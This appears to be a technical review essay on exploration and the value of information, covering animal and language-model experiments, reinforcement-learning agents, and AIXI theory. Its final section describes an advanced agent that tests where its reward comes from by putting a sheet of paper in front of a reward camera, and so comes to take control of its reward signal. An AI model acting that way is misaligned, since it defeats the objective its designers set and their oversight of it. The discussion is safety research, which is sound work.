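Jahn, Grohn and colleagues had already tried a similar control with three rhesus monkeys in *Neural responses in macaque prefrontal cortex are linked to strategic exploration* (2023). The monkeys first saw four samples from two options, with at least one from each. Each sample was a bar whose length represented 0 to 10 drops of juice. The monkeys then made either one choice or four. They saw only the chosen option's result in 41 sessions, and both options' results in 40 sessions.

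On their first choice, the monkeys usually took the option with the higher expected payoff. When they saw only the result of their own choice, expected payoffs influenced them less in long games than in short ones (p = 0.016). When they saw both results, the length of the game made no detectable difference (p = 0.66). They therefore seemed to explore more only when they could learn something useful by exploring, as the value of information predicts.

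But this exploration was random. The monkeys tended to avoid the more uncertain option, and did so about equally in short and long games, so Jahn and colleagues found no sign of directed exploration. Their results don't contradict Nussenbaum and Daw's, which concern people's preference for the uncertain option. The contrast between the two kinds of session is also less certain than it looks, because the study used only three animals and reported separate p-values for each kind.

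In brain scans, activity in the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlling decisions, partly matched the value of information. It was highest in long games where the monkeys saw only the result of their own choice, which are the games where exploration is useful. However, the length of the game and the type of feedback had separate, additive effects on this activity. The value of information should depend on the two in combination, because it is zero unless the game is long and the monkey has to choose an option to learn about it.

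### Language models

A language model can play the Horizon task from a written description. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues gave it to 35 models in *CogBench* (2024), including GPT-4, Claude 2 and many versions of Llama 2. The prompt listed the first four payoffs, stated how many rounds remained and told the model to maximise its winnings over those rounds. To measure directed exploration, they used a regression to estimate how much the number of remaining rounds affected the model's first choice when more of the first four payoffs had come from one option than the other.

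Seven of the best-known language models were compared with people on a scale where 0 is a random player and 1 is the average person. All except Google's text-bison won more than people did. Yet they explored less than people, apart from one version of Llama 2 that showed more random exploration. These models scored high mainly by choosing whichever machine had paid more so far.

Such high scores are possible because exploration adds little to the total. Under the same assumptions as the earlier 4-point estimate, starting with the less familiar machine gains at most about 7 points over six choices, in a game where a player typically wins around 300. People can easily lose more than that by choosing inconsistently. A high score is therefore very weak evidence that a model responds to the horizon.

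The measure of random exploration also has a weakness, because Coda-Forno and colleagues set the models to always give the same answer to the same prompt. The models' choices could therefore vary only from one set of payoffs to another, whereas people's choices can vary even when they see identical payoffs. This setting would not have prevented directed exploration, since a model could still have switched to the less familiar machine whenever the prompt mentioned six rounds.

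In 2025, Namazova and colleagues tested a newer model, Centaur, which other researchers had made by training Meta's Llama 3.1 on human choices from 160 experiments, including the Horizon task. Given a person's earlier choices and payoffs, Centaur predicted their next choice about as well as a psychological model fitted to the task.

Namazova and colleagues then let Centaur make its own choices in the games that the 31 original participants had played. Centaur did not show the difference between short and long games that people show. Its share of correct choices also did not rise over a long game, whereas people's rises as they move from exploring to using what they have learned. They measured how often Centaur chose the machine with the higher true average, which is a less direct measure than the information bonus.

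A model can predict people well and still play differently from them, because a person's recent choices are a good guide to the next one. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a model that usually repeats the last choice. In a game where the better option changes halfway through, it predicts most of a person's choices correctly and misses only the person's switch. When it plays by itself, it tends to stay with the same option and never adapts. Centaur could likewise use a person's record to predict their choices without itself tending to explore when more choices remain.

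Models that reason before answering may do better, although the available evidence comes from other games and does not cover the models of 2026. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) found that reasoning increased directed exploration in ordinary slot-machine games, but OpenAI's o3-mini still settled too early on whichever option was ahead. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested models on Little Alchemy 2, a game of combining elements to discover new ones. Most explored less effectively than people, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better.

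## Artificial agents trained or built only to maximise reward

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error, strengthening whatever behaviour earns more reward. In theory, an agent that maximises long-run reward needs no separate reason to try unfamiliar actions, because it will run any experiment that it expects to increase later reward by more than the reward it gives up. For this to happen in practice, the agent's training or planning must also find those later gains. Designers often assume that the agent does need a separate reason, so they make it act at random some of the time or give it a bonus for novelty or information.

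### Exploration without a bonus

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed that an agent trained only for reward will explore under three conditions. Its world must stay the same long enough for it to reuse what it learns, it must remember what happened, and its training must credit early actions with the rewards they lead to later. They then removed each condition in turn.

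The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, which was fine-tuned to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. One task was a three-armed bandit with one pull per episode. The other was Frozen Lake, a grid on which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Reaching the goal in t steps gave a reward of 1/t, so shorter routes were rewarded more. After each episode, the arms or the grid had a 1 in n chance of changing, so information stayed useful for n episodes on average.

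The table shows the agents' scores on a scale where 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of an oracle that already knows the best actions. Memory is the number of tokens (small units of text) that the agent could look back at.

| Condition | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions (n = 30, memory of 1,024) | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| n = 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| n = 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
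| n = 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| Memory of 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 | −0.052 | not reported |
| No credit for later episodes | no appreciable drop | 0.408 |

Removing the recurring structure or the memory lowered the score to that of random play. But these scores measure payoff, not experimentation. When n is 1, the bandit changes after every pull, so even a perfect planner would score 0.

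The long horizon mattered in only one of the two tasks. In the main setting, training discounted future reward by a factor of 0.9 per episode. Changing this factor to 0 produced a myopic agent, which learned to maximise reward only in the current episode. This cut the score in Frozen Lake from 0.670 to 0.408 but made no appreciable difference in the bandit.

Rentschler and Roberts attribute the bandit result to what they call pseudo-Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling, which grew out of Thompson's 1933 paper, draws a plausible success rate for each option from the agent's current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Uncertain options sometimes get a high draw, so the agent tries them without planning to learn. A network trained on immediate reward would normally estimate each option's average reward instead of drawing a random value. But the fine-tuned model's choices varied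 with irrelevant details of its record, widely at first and less as evidence built up. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that this variation acts like a random draw. They think these draws are too inaccurate to replace a long horizon in Frozen Lake, where the model has to estimate rewards many steps ahead. They describe this mechanism as an empirical proposal without a theoretical proof.

The bandit result may have a simpler explanation. The three arms start out equal, so a myopic agent loses nothing by trying any of them, and it switches to another after a failure. If every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a myopic Bayesian stays with an arm until its failures outnumber its successes. The agent has a two-thirds chance of settling permanently on one arm before it has abandoned all three, and that arm yields an average reward of 0.81 per pull. Even if the agent averaged only a third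 of a unit per pull in the remaining cases, it would score about 0.6 in a long block of pulls. A high score in this bandit is therefore weak evidence of deliberate experimentation.

### When exploring costs reward during training

Rentschler and Roberts trained their agents on records of random play, so the agents saw the results of unfamiliar actions whether or not they would have chosen those actions. Agents that learn from their own choices can miss this evidence. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) tested such agents on a bandit in which one arm always pays 0.5. The other arms' payoffs average 0 across arms, but the best of them usually pays more than 0.5. Over 100 pulls, an agent should search for the best arm and then stay with it.

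Norman and Clune used RL², which gives an agent memory and trains it on total reward over the whole sequence. In four of five training runs, the agent learned to pull only the safe arm, for a total reward of 50. The average over all five runs was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. When they reduced the safe arm's payoff to 0, so that exploring no longer meant giving up reward, RL² did well.

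The agent's objective covered all 100 pulls, so a short horizon can't explain the failure. At the start of training, the agent could not yet use what it found, so exploring lowered its total reward and it learned not to explore. It then never found the good arms, so it could not learn to exploit them. The farmer with a look-ahead depth of one had a similar problem, because the first soil test looked worthless without a plan for the second.

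Norman and Clune's solution is to train one policy to explore and another to exploit, and to combine them only afterwards. The exploring policy succeeds when it helps the exploiting one do better, so its own losses don't count against it. Training them separately raised the average total to 127.7. But it also leaves penalties for dangerous actions with little effect on the exploring policy. Their example is a robot chef that endangers people while trying out a recipe.

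*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports a similar trap in other tasks. Agents trained on reward alone settled into poor behaviour when exploratory actions carried a small, avoidable penalty, even though the penalty left the best policy unchanged. An exploration bonus fixed this.

These failures are compatible with a more optimistic result. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) found that agents with memory, trained across many prediction and bandit tasks, came to behave much like ideal Bayesian agents. They also showed that an ideal Bayesian agent is a fixed point of this training, so further training would not change it, but this does not guarantee that training from a random start will reach that point.

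Longer horizons can also change how language models explore. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on its total reward over three attempts at the same task, with written reflections between attempts. In Minesweeper, it succeeded on its first attempt 44.1% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the best model trained on separate attempts. Within three attempts, it succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the other model. Training over several attempts seems to have lowered early success and raised later success, although training on reflections may account for part of the difference. The best discount factor between attempts was about 0.9 in Minesweeper but about 0.6 in a box-pushing puzzle and a shopping task, so a longer horizon did not always help.

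### Planners with and without an information bonus

A planner that calculates the effects of its actions avoids the problems of training. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, compared two planners that can pay for tests before making a final decision. Both score a test as

−cost + w × information gain + γ × expected value of what follows

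Information gain is the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its beliefs. The reward-only planner has w = 0, and the other has w = 1. Cooper and Velasquez derive the weight of 1 from active inference, a theory that treats choosing actions as a form of Bayesian inference.

In the Tiger task, the agent listens to find out which of two choices is safe, and listening loses it 1 point. The right choice earns 10 points and the wrong one loses 100. In Diagnosis, the agent uses two kinds of test to identify one of four conditions. Each test loses it 1 point, a correct answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 50. In Bandit, it loses 0.5 points to inspect one of four arms before choosing one, then earns 10 for the best arm or 1 for any other. The look-ahead depth was six tests in Tiger, three in Diagnosis and two in Bandit. The table gives averages over 500 episodes.

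| Task | Discount factor | Tests, reward only | Tests, with bonus | Success, reward only | Success, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.90 | 2.75 | 4.10 | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Tiger | 0.95 | 4.20 | 4.26 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Tiger | 0.99 | 4.12 | 4.38 | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Tiger | 1.00 | 4.09 | 4.21 | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Diagnosis | 0.90 | 5.88 | 5.82 | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| Diagnosis | 0.95 | 6.04 | 6.08 | 88.2% | 89.2% |
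| Diagnosis | 0.99 | 5.77 | 9.88 | 90.2% | 97.2% |
| Diagnosis | 1.00 | 5.83 | 9.74 | 89.6% | 97.4% |
| Bandit | 0.90 | 2.11 | 2.06 | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Bandit | 0.95 | 2.05 | 2.06 | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Bandit | 0.99 | 2.38 | 4.95 | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| Bandit | 1.00 | 3.49 | 5.22 | 70.0% | 86.2% |

The reward-only planner runs tests even with heavy discounting, so it does not need a bonus to experiment. In Diagnosis and Bandit, the bonus leads to many more tests at discount factors of 0.99 and 1, but makes almost no difference at 0.9 and 0.95.

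In the diagnosis problem, the four conditions are the possible combinations of answers to two yes-or-no questions, and each test answers one question correctly 80% of the time. An agent that stops once one answer to each question is ahead by two results will be right 88.6% of the time, after an average of 5.9 tests. This matches the reward-only planner at every discount factor. If the agent waits for a lead of three, it will be right 96.9% of the time, after an average of 9.7 tests, which matches the planner with the bonus at discount factors of 0.99 and 1.

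Once both leads are two, only three contrary results in a row could change the diagnosis. A planning horizon of three tests is just long enough to include this possibility. Without discounting, continuing improves the expected outcome by 1.28 but costs 1.31 in fees, so the reward-only planner stops. The other planner continues because its bonus adds about 0.09 to the value of continuing.

Discounting makes further testing less attractive because each test delays the final payoff. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loss from delay is about 0.04, and the bonus still outweighs it. At 0.95, the loss is about 0.19, and both planners stop at the same point. This loss seems a better explanation than Cooper and Velasquez's claim that heavy discounting shortens the effective horizon below the number of observations the agent needs. The effective horizon at 0.95 is about 20 periods, and the longer plan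 takes only about ten tests.

A reward-only planner with no discounting and unlimited look-ahead would also continue, because waiting for a lead of three on the first question would improve the expected outcome by 2.45 and cost 1.90 in fees. In Diagnosis, the bonus therefore makes up for too short a look-ahead.

A bonus can also cause too much testing. With a weight of 100 in Bandit, the planner made 12.4 inspections and chose correctly 99.8% of the time. Its average reward was 3.78, compared with 6.27 for a weight of 1 and 5.65 for no bonus. Even a weight of 1 led to too many tests in a task where mistakes reduced the reward only slightly.

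Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives a more general account of what a bonus can replace. Wei considers a planner that, like the passive central bank, expects never to update its beliefs. For this planner, the benefit of taking the next observation into account is at most

largest reward per step / (1 − γ) × √(2 × information gain)

This limit rises with the information gain and the effective horizon, so a bonus for information can partly correct the passive planner's mistake. A planner that expects to update its beliefs already includes the value of information in its estimate of future rewards, so a bonus may lead it to earn less reward.

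### Bayes-adaptive decision processes

Cooper and Velasquez's planners know how their world works and are unsure only about its hidden state. An agent may also be unsure what its actions do. A Bayes-adaptive decision process describes this problem by combining the agent's physical state s with its belief state p. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, call the pair a hyperstate. The value of action a with k steps left is

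Qₖ(s, p, a) = R(s, a) + Σₘ p(m) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, m) Vₖ₋₁(s′, p′)

Here R is the immediate reward, m is a world-model, s′ is the next physical state and p′ is the posterior after the agent sees s′. V is the value of the best action at the next step. The formula has no bonus for information. An experiment is valuable because it leads to a p′ from which the agent can earn more reward.

An agent can rarely calculate this exactly because there are so many belief states. With ten world-models and every probability rounded to a whole percentage, the agent has about 4 trillion possible belief states for each physical state. The Gittins index avoids this problem for bandits with independent options, but not for worlds where actions also change the physical state.

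### A one-step approximation

According to *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), Richard Dearden and colleagues were the first to use the value of information in reinforcement learning, in 1998. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) applies their method to an agent that is learning a model of its world. The agent samples possible world-models from its posterior, solves each one as if it were true, and records the long-run value q of each action, which gives a range of possible values for every action.

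The agent then asks how much it would gain by learning one action's true value. If the action is not its current favourite, the gain is the amount by which q exceeds the favourite's expected value, or zero if it doesn't. If the action is the favourite, the gain is the amount by which q falls short of the second-best action's expected value, or zero if it doesn't. Averaging over the possible values of q gives the value of perfect information about that action, VPI(a). The agent chooses the action with the highest

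E[q(a)] + VPI(a)

For example, suppose the favourite is known to be worth 10, and another action is worth 20 with probability 1/4 and 4 otherwise. The other action has an expected value of 8. Learning its true value would gain 10 a quarter of the time, so its VPI is 2.5. The sum is 10.5, which is more than 10, so the agent tries the other action. If the possible values were 14 and 6, with the same probabilities, the expected value would still be 8, but VPI would be only 1. The sum would be 9, and the agent would keep to its favourite.

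The added term works like a bonus, but it is based on how a discovery could affect reward, and it disappears once no likely discovery would change the agent's choice. In two small mazes with a trap that carried a penalty of 10, agents using this method did better early on than agents using a standard method, partly because they avoided the trap after a few visits.

The approximation overvalues an action if a single try would reveal little about its true value, and it can undervalue experiments that are useful only in combination. Dearden and colleagues acknowledge that finding the actual value of information would require planning over belief states.

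### The information horizon

Exact planning is easier if the agent will soon have nothing left to learn. Arumugam and Singh define the information horizon of a policy as the first step by which an agent following it is certain of the true world-model, whatever it has observed. The information horizon of the problem is the longest information horizon of any possible policy.

Once the agent is certain of model m, Bayes' rule can't change its beliefs, so p′ always equals p. The planning formula becomes

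Qₖ(s, m, a) = R(s, a) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a, m) Vₖ₋₁(s′, m)

After the information horizon, the ordinary formula for a known world applies. Actions still affect the physical state, but none can improve the agent's beliefs, so further experiments have zero value. A planner can therefore solve each possible world separately for these later steps, and include beliefs in its plan only for the steps before the horizon.

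Under this strict definition, the farmer's problem has no finite information horizon, because a farmer who never tests never learns which model is true. Even repeated use of the 80% soil kit never produces complete certainty. Arumugam and Singh suggest considering fewer policies, or treating beliefs close to certainty as certain, which makes the calculation easier but introduces errors. They acknowledge that designers will seldom know the information horizon in advance.

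Rewards after the information horizon still affect whether an earlier experiment is worthwhile. If the farmer buys the laboratory test, there is nothing more to learn after the first step, so a look-ahead depth of one is enough to value the test correctly. But the test is worth its price only if the farmer counts more than 50 years of harvests.

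## A Bayesian agent that considers every computable world

The central bank in Cogley and colleagues' model started with only two theories of inflation. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every world a computer program could simulate and plans as many steps ahead as its horizon allows. If AIXI stops testing too soon, the reason can't be a missing hypothesis or a look-ahead that falls short of its horizon.

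### Programs as world-models

At each step t, AIXI takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. A world-model is a program q that takes the agent's actions as input and prints percepts. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a program of ℓ(q) bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. With a discount weight γₜ on the reward at each step, AIXI chooses

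aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₙ) Σ(eₙ) [γₜrₜ + … + γₙrₙ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers the programs that print exactly the percepts e₁ to eₙ when given the actions a₁ to aₙ. This excludes programs that fail to reproduce the past percepts, which is how the formula applies Bayes' rule. The bracket is the discounted reward up to step n, the last step the agent counts. Each max picks the best action at one step, and each Σ before the bracket sums over the percepts that could follow.

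Because the maxima and sums alternate, each later action can depend on everything the agent will have seen by then. The plan therefore accounts for the value of information without a separate bonus for exploring. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says that caring about future reward may lead AIXI to explore.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no procedure can always tell whether a program will ever print the required percepts. Computable approximations exist, but according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), brute-force versions need very rapidly growing computing power to improve linearly.

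Each extra bit in a world's program halves that world's prior probability. If a test is useful only for detecting one unlikely world, and the agent gives up reward only once to run it, each extra bit in that world's program also halves the test's value and doubles its break-even horizon. Ten extra bits make the horizon about 1,000 times as long.

### A horizon that grows with age

AIXI's effective horizon is the total weight of the present and future divided by the weight of the present step:

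effective horizon at step t = (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + …) / γₜ

With the usual weights, γₜ = γᵗ, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) at every step. With γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), the weights from step t onwards add up to 1/t, so the effective horizon is t + 1. The agent looks about 20 steps ahead at step 20 and about 1,000 steps ahead at step 1,000. Hutter finds this natural, since people aged k rarely plan more than k years ahead. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* recommends the similar weights 1/t².

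Planning over an infinite horizon without discounting can make an agent postpone reward forever. In one of Hutter's examples, an agent earns l days of holiday by first working √l days in a row, and only the holidays bring reward. If it has 110 days to live, it should work for 10 and rest for 100. An agent with no last day can always get more holiday per day of work by working a little longer first, so it keeps working and never takes a holiday.

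### Why AIXI may stop testing

AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it generally does not learn the value of actions it avoids. So although Hutter expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", it can abandon a good option for ever, like the bandit player who switches to the known machine.

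Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming, 1/4 to it being step 0, 1/12 to step 1, and smaller probabilities to later steps.

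With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at step 0 and then keeping whichever action looks better is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875 per step. Always taking action 0 is worth 0.5, so the agent should try action 1. But if action 1 fails at step 100, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Any plan that tries it again is then worth at most 1/103 + 102/103 × 0.45 = 0.455, which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore never tries action 1 again, even if it would have given a reward of 1 from step 101 onwards.

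A higher discount factor only postpones the end of testing. The agent stops testing for good after a failure at step 8 or later if the discount factor is 0.9, and at step 98 or later if it is 0.99. An agent whose horizon grows with its age keeps testing, because another test becomes worthwhile once its age has roughly doubled since the last failure.

### What any agent can achieve in the long run

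*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for an agent that might face any computable world. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well, from its current situation, as an agent that knows the true world. A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to do so on average over time, so it can keep making serious mistakes if they become rare enough.

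Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard. Orseau disproved this in 2010 in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* and extended the result to infinite horizons and to any fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter explain that the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

They then asked what any agent, Bayesian or not, could achieve in deterministic worlds. For any computable discount function, no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard, because the world could change unnoticed once the agent stops exploring. A computable deterministic agent can't meet even the weak standard, because its own program can be used to build a world that rewards only the actions it doesn't take.

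An uncomputable agent with a constant discount factor can meet the weak standard. At step t, Lattimore and Hutter's agent has probability 1/t of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log t steps. Between bursts, it acts on the first world-model in its list that fits everything it has seen.

If the weights are 1/(t(t + 1)), however, no agent meets the weak standard. Suppose that in one world, the first action gives a reward of 1/2 and the second gives 1/4. In a rival world, the second action starts to give 1, but only after the agent has taken it at every step from some step t to step 2t. If the agent's horizon is as long as its past, pursuing that reward is worth at least 5/8 per step. But each test takes as long as the agent's life so far, and when it ends, the agent's average value is at least 1/64 below the best possible. The agent therefore fails in the first world if it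 keeps running these tests, and in the rival world if it stops. A growing horizon gives the agent a reason to keep testing, but it also makes the agent care about rewards that it could find only through longer and longer tests.

### Dogmatic priors

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so AIXI's prior does too. Changing the language adds at most a constant to the number of errors made by an agent that only predicts, but Leike and Hutter show that the choice of language can determine everything AIXI does.

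The construction starts with any computable habit, meaning a fixed rule for choosing actions. It adds a world-model that matches the ordinary mixture of models while the agent follows the habit, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. This model gets a probability of 1/(1 + ε), and the ordinary mixture gets ε/(1 + ε). The two make identical predictions as long as the agent follows the habit, so its observations cannot change their odds.

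Rewards never exceed 1, so departing from the habit is worth at most ε/(1 + ε) per step. AIXI will therefore keep to the habit whenever it expects more than ε from it. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure would end all reward, so it will keep to a habit that gives a reward of 0.02 even when another action would give 1.

For example, suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction of a binary sequence, and by following its habit it predicts every third bit correctly. Its average reward is 1/3, less than the 1/2 it would get by tossing a coin, but an agent with this prior never departs from the habit.

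An agent with a horizon of one step does learn to predict the sequence. On two steps out of three, it can see that the habit is about to fail, so it loses nothing by departing from it. Leike and Hutter call this agent "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". A more far-sighted agent would risk all the rewards that the habit will bring later, so in this case a longer horizon leads to less testing.

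These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter consider the languages behind them unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural" for such languages. Requiring that each language can simulate some reference language with a short extra program would not exclude all dogmatic priors, because with ε = 0.01 the dogmatic language needs only seven extra bits to run any ordinary program. The requirement also leaves open which reference language to use.

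The result also undermines other claims that AIXI is optimal. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes it as Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every world and better in one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto-optimal, because some computable world rewards it and punishes its rivals. *From AGI to ASI* discusses a measure of intelligence on which AIXI has the highest possible score by definition. But that score averages over worlds using the same kind of prior, so a different language can give AIXI a score close to the minimum.

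### When the horizon cancels

A test that risks a permanent loss is a problem even under a reasonable prior. Suppose the farmer can find out about a new variety only by sowing it. With probability 0.1 it suits the soil and raises every later harvest by 0.5. Otherwise it brings in a fungus that lowers every later harvest by 0.5. Over H years, sowing it is worth

H × (0.1 × 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5) = −0.4H

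The tenant with a 20-year lease would lose 8 on average, and the owner who plans for 60 years would lose 24. No horizon makes the test worthwhile, because H multiplies the possible loss as well as the possible gain. Discounting doesn't help either, since it only replaces H with another positive number.

More generally, suppose a test brings a permanent gain of g per period with probability p and a permanent loss of d otherwise. It is worthwhile only if

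p / (1 − p) > d / g

This condition does not depend on the horizon. When g and d are equal, the agent must already think success is more likely than failure. But with a one-time loss, any prior above zero was enough for a sufficiently patient agent.

The horizon matters again if the damage is temporary or if the farmer can learn the answer safely. If the fungus dies out after 10 years, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 and the expected gain is 0.05 per year, so the break-even horizon is 90 years. A laboratory test that costs 5 and shows whether the variety suits the soil would pay for itself after 100 years. A patient agent that faces a permanent risk therefore has more reason than an impatient one to look for indirect evidence. Under a dogmatic prior no such evidence exists, because the agent can learn what happens when it departs from the habit only by departing from it.

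This fits an exception that Leike and Hutter mention. Bayesian agents become strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of worlds where they can always return to any earlier state, if their horizon grows without limit. Mistakes in these worlds do limited harm, while the value of correcting them keeps increasing as the horizon grows.

Sometimes no test is possible. In another of Hutter's examples, the agent's first action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 forever or 0 forever, and the two possible worlds differ in which action leads to which reward. Any agent that doesn't already know which world it is in must fail in one of them.

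### Exploring beyond the value of information

An agent can avoid settling too early if it explores more than the value of information justifies. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) describes a version of Thompson sampling in which the agent draws a whole world-model, instead of a success rate for each option, and acts on it for a while before drawing again. The true world never loses all its probability, so the agent keeps drawing it. The agent also tests and eventually rejects models that wrongly predict more reward.

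The agent's expected shortfall approaches zero in every world of the class it considers, even where mistakes are permanent. If it can recover from its mistakes, its total loss grows more slowly than time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling as a remedy for bad priors such as the dogmatic one. With this method, an agent that is 99% sure of disaster would still act on another of its models about 1% of the time.

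*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Inq that meets the strong standard. For every length m, Inq finds the m-step "expedition" from which it expects to learn the most. It follows each expedition with a probability proportional to the expected information gain, up to a limit of 1/(m²(m + 1)). There is only a finite amount to learn, so exploration fades away as the agent learns it. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility result does not apply to Inq because Inq explores at random.

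The proof requires the agent's horizon to be bounded, as it is under a constant discount factor. Cohen and colleagues suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can meet the strong standard in all computable worlds, because its horizon may grow faster than it can learn about the distant future.

They also tested an approximate version of Inq on grids with one source of reward. On a 20 × 20 grid it did better than Thompson sampling, probably because the Thompson agent moved at random whenever it drew a model in which the reward was too far away to plan for. Inq instead kept heading for cells it had not visited.

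### The price of trying everything

Both standards compare an agent with the best it could do from its current position. An agent that destroys itself on the first step therefore counts as optimal, because nothing it could do afterwards would bring more reward. Leike and Hutter already doubted the weak standard for this reason, and *AIXIjs* (2017) warns that an agent in an uncertain world with traps can meet such standards only by exploring boldly enough to fall into the traps.

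In the 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and the true world never offers endless near-maximal reward, then every possible event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent's destruction is one such event, so the agent eventually either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent with normal powers could always find some way to destroy itself. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents.

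The proof first shows that, to be optimal in every computable world, the agent must keep trying every course of action without end. Suppose it tries one only a finite number of times, although it has endless opportunities. There is a computable world that matches everything it has seen, but in which one more attempt would bring maximal reward forever. The agent would miss that reward, so it isn't optimal in that world. It must therefore keep repeating even courses of action that could destroy it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of doing so, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

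As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something valuable every day. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

The theorem covers agents that must eventually do well in every computable world, however improbable. AIXI doesn't have to meet that requirement, and Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. But its safety then depends on its prior. A prior that gives too little weight to traps could lead AIXI into one, while a dogmatic prior would keep it from ever trying anything new.

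The paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. If its horizon is bounded, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers approaches zero. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, and the designers must be able to trust the mentor not to do anything disastrous.

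AIXI may also underestimate the risk of experiments that could damage its own reasoning. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI treats itself as outside its world, with a policy that nothing in the world can overwrite. It can represent a world where all reward stops, but its plans always assume that it will keep choosing the best action. The proof that free information never hurts relies on the same assumption.

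AIXI also pursues only the reward in its percepts. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a wide range of other goals, but long-run guarantees remain hard to prove for any agent that must handle so many possible worlds.

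## An agent that tests where its reward comes from

AIXI weighs many programs that explain the same history of rewards but can differ in what they make the reward depend on. The agent may gain by finding out which program is right. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent may conclude that its reward depends on a signal rather than on what the signal reports. It would then have a reason to take control of the signal, and researchers often call this wireheading. An experiment can lead the agent to this conclusion about its reward, but the experiment is worthwhile only if the agent plans far enough ahead.

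### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will learn which actions raise the number and so make the world better. Real designers would also have to find a way to measure how good the world is, but the magic box removes that problem.

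Two world-models explain the agent's past rewards. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both models have predicted every past reward equally well. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the models therefore still equal the prior odds, no matter how many rewards the agent has observed.

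The agent can tell the models apart by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent will receive 1, because the reading program passes on the number it reads from the camera. If the models assume that numbers are read without error, this result rules out the distal model.

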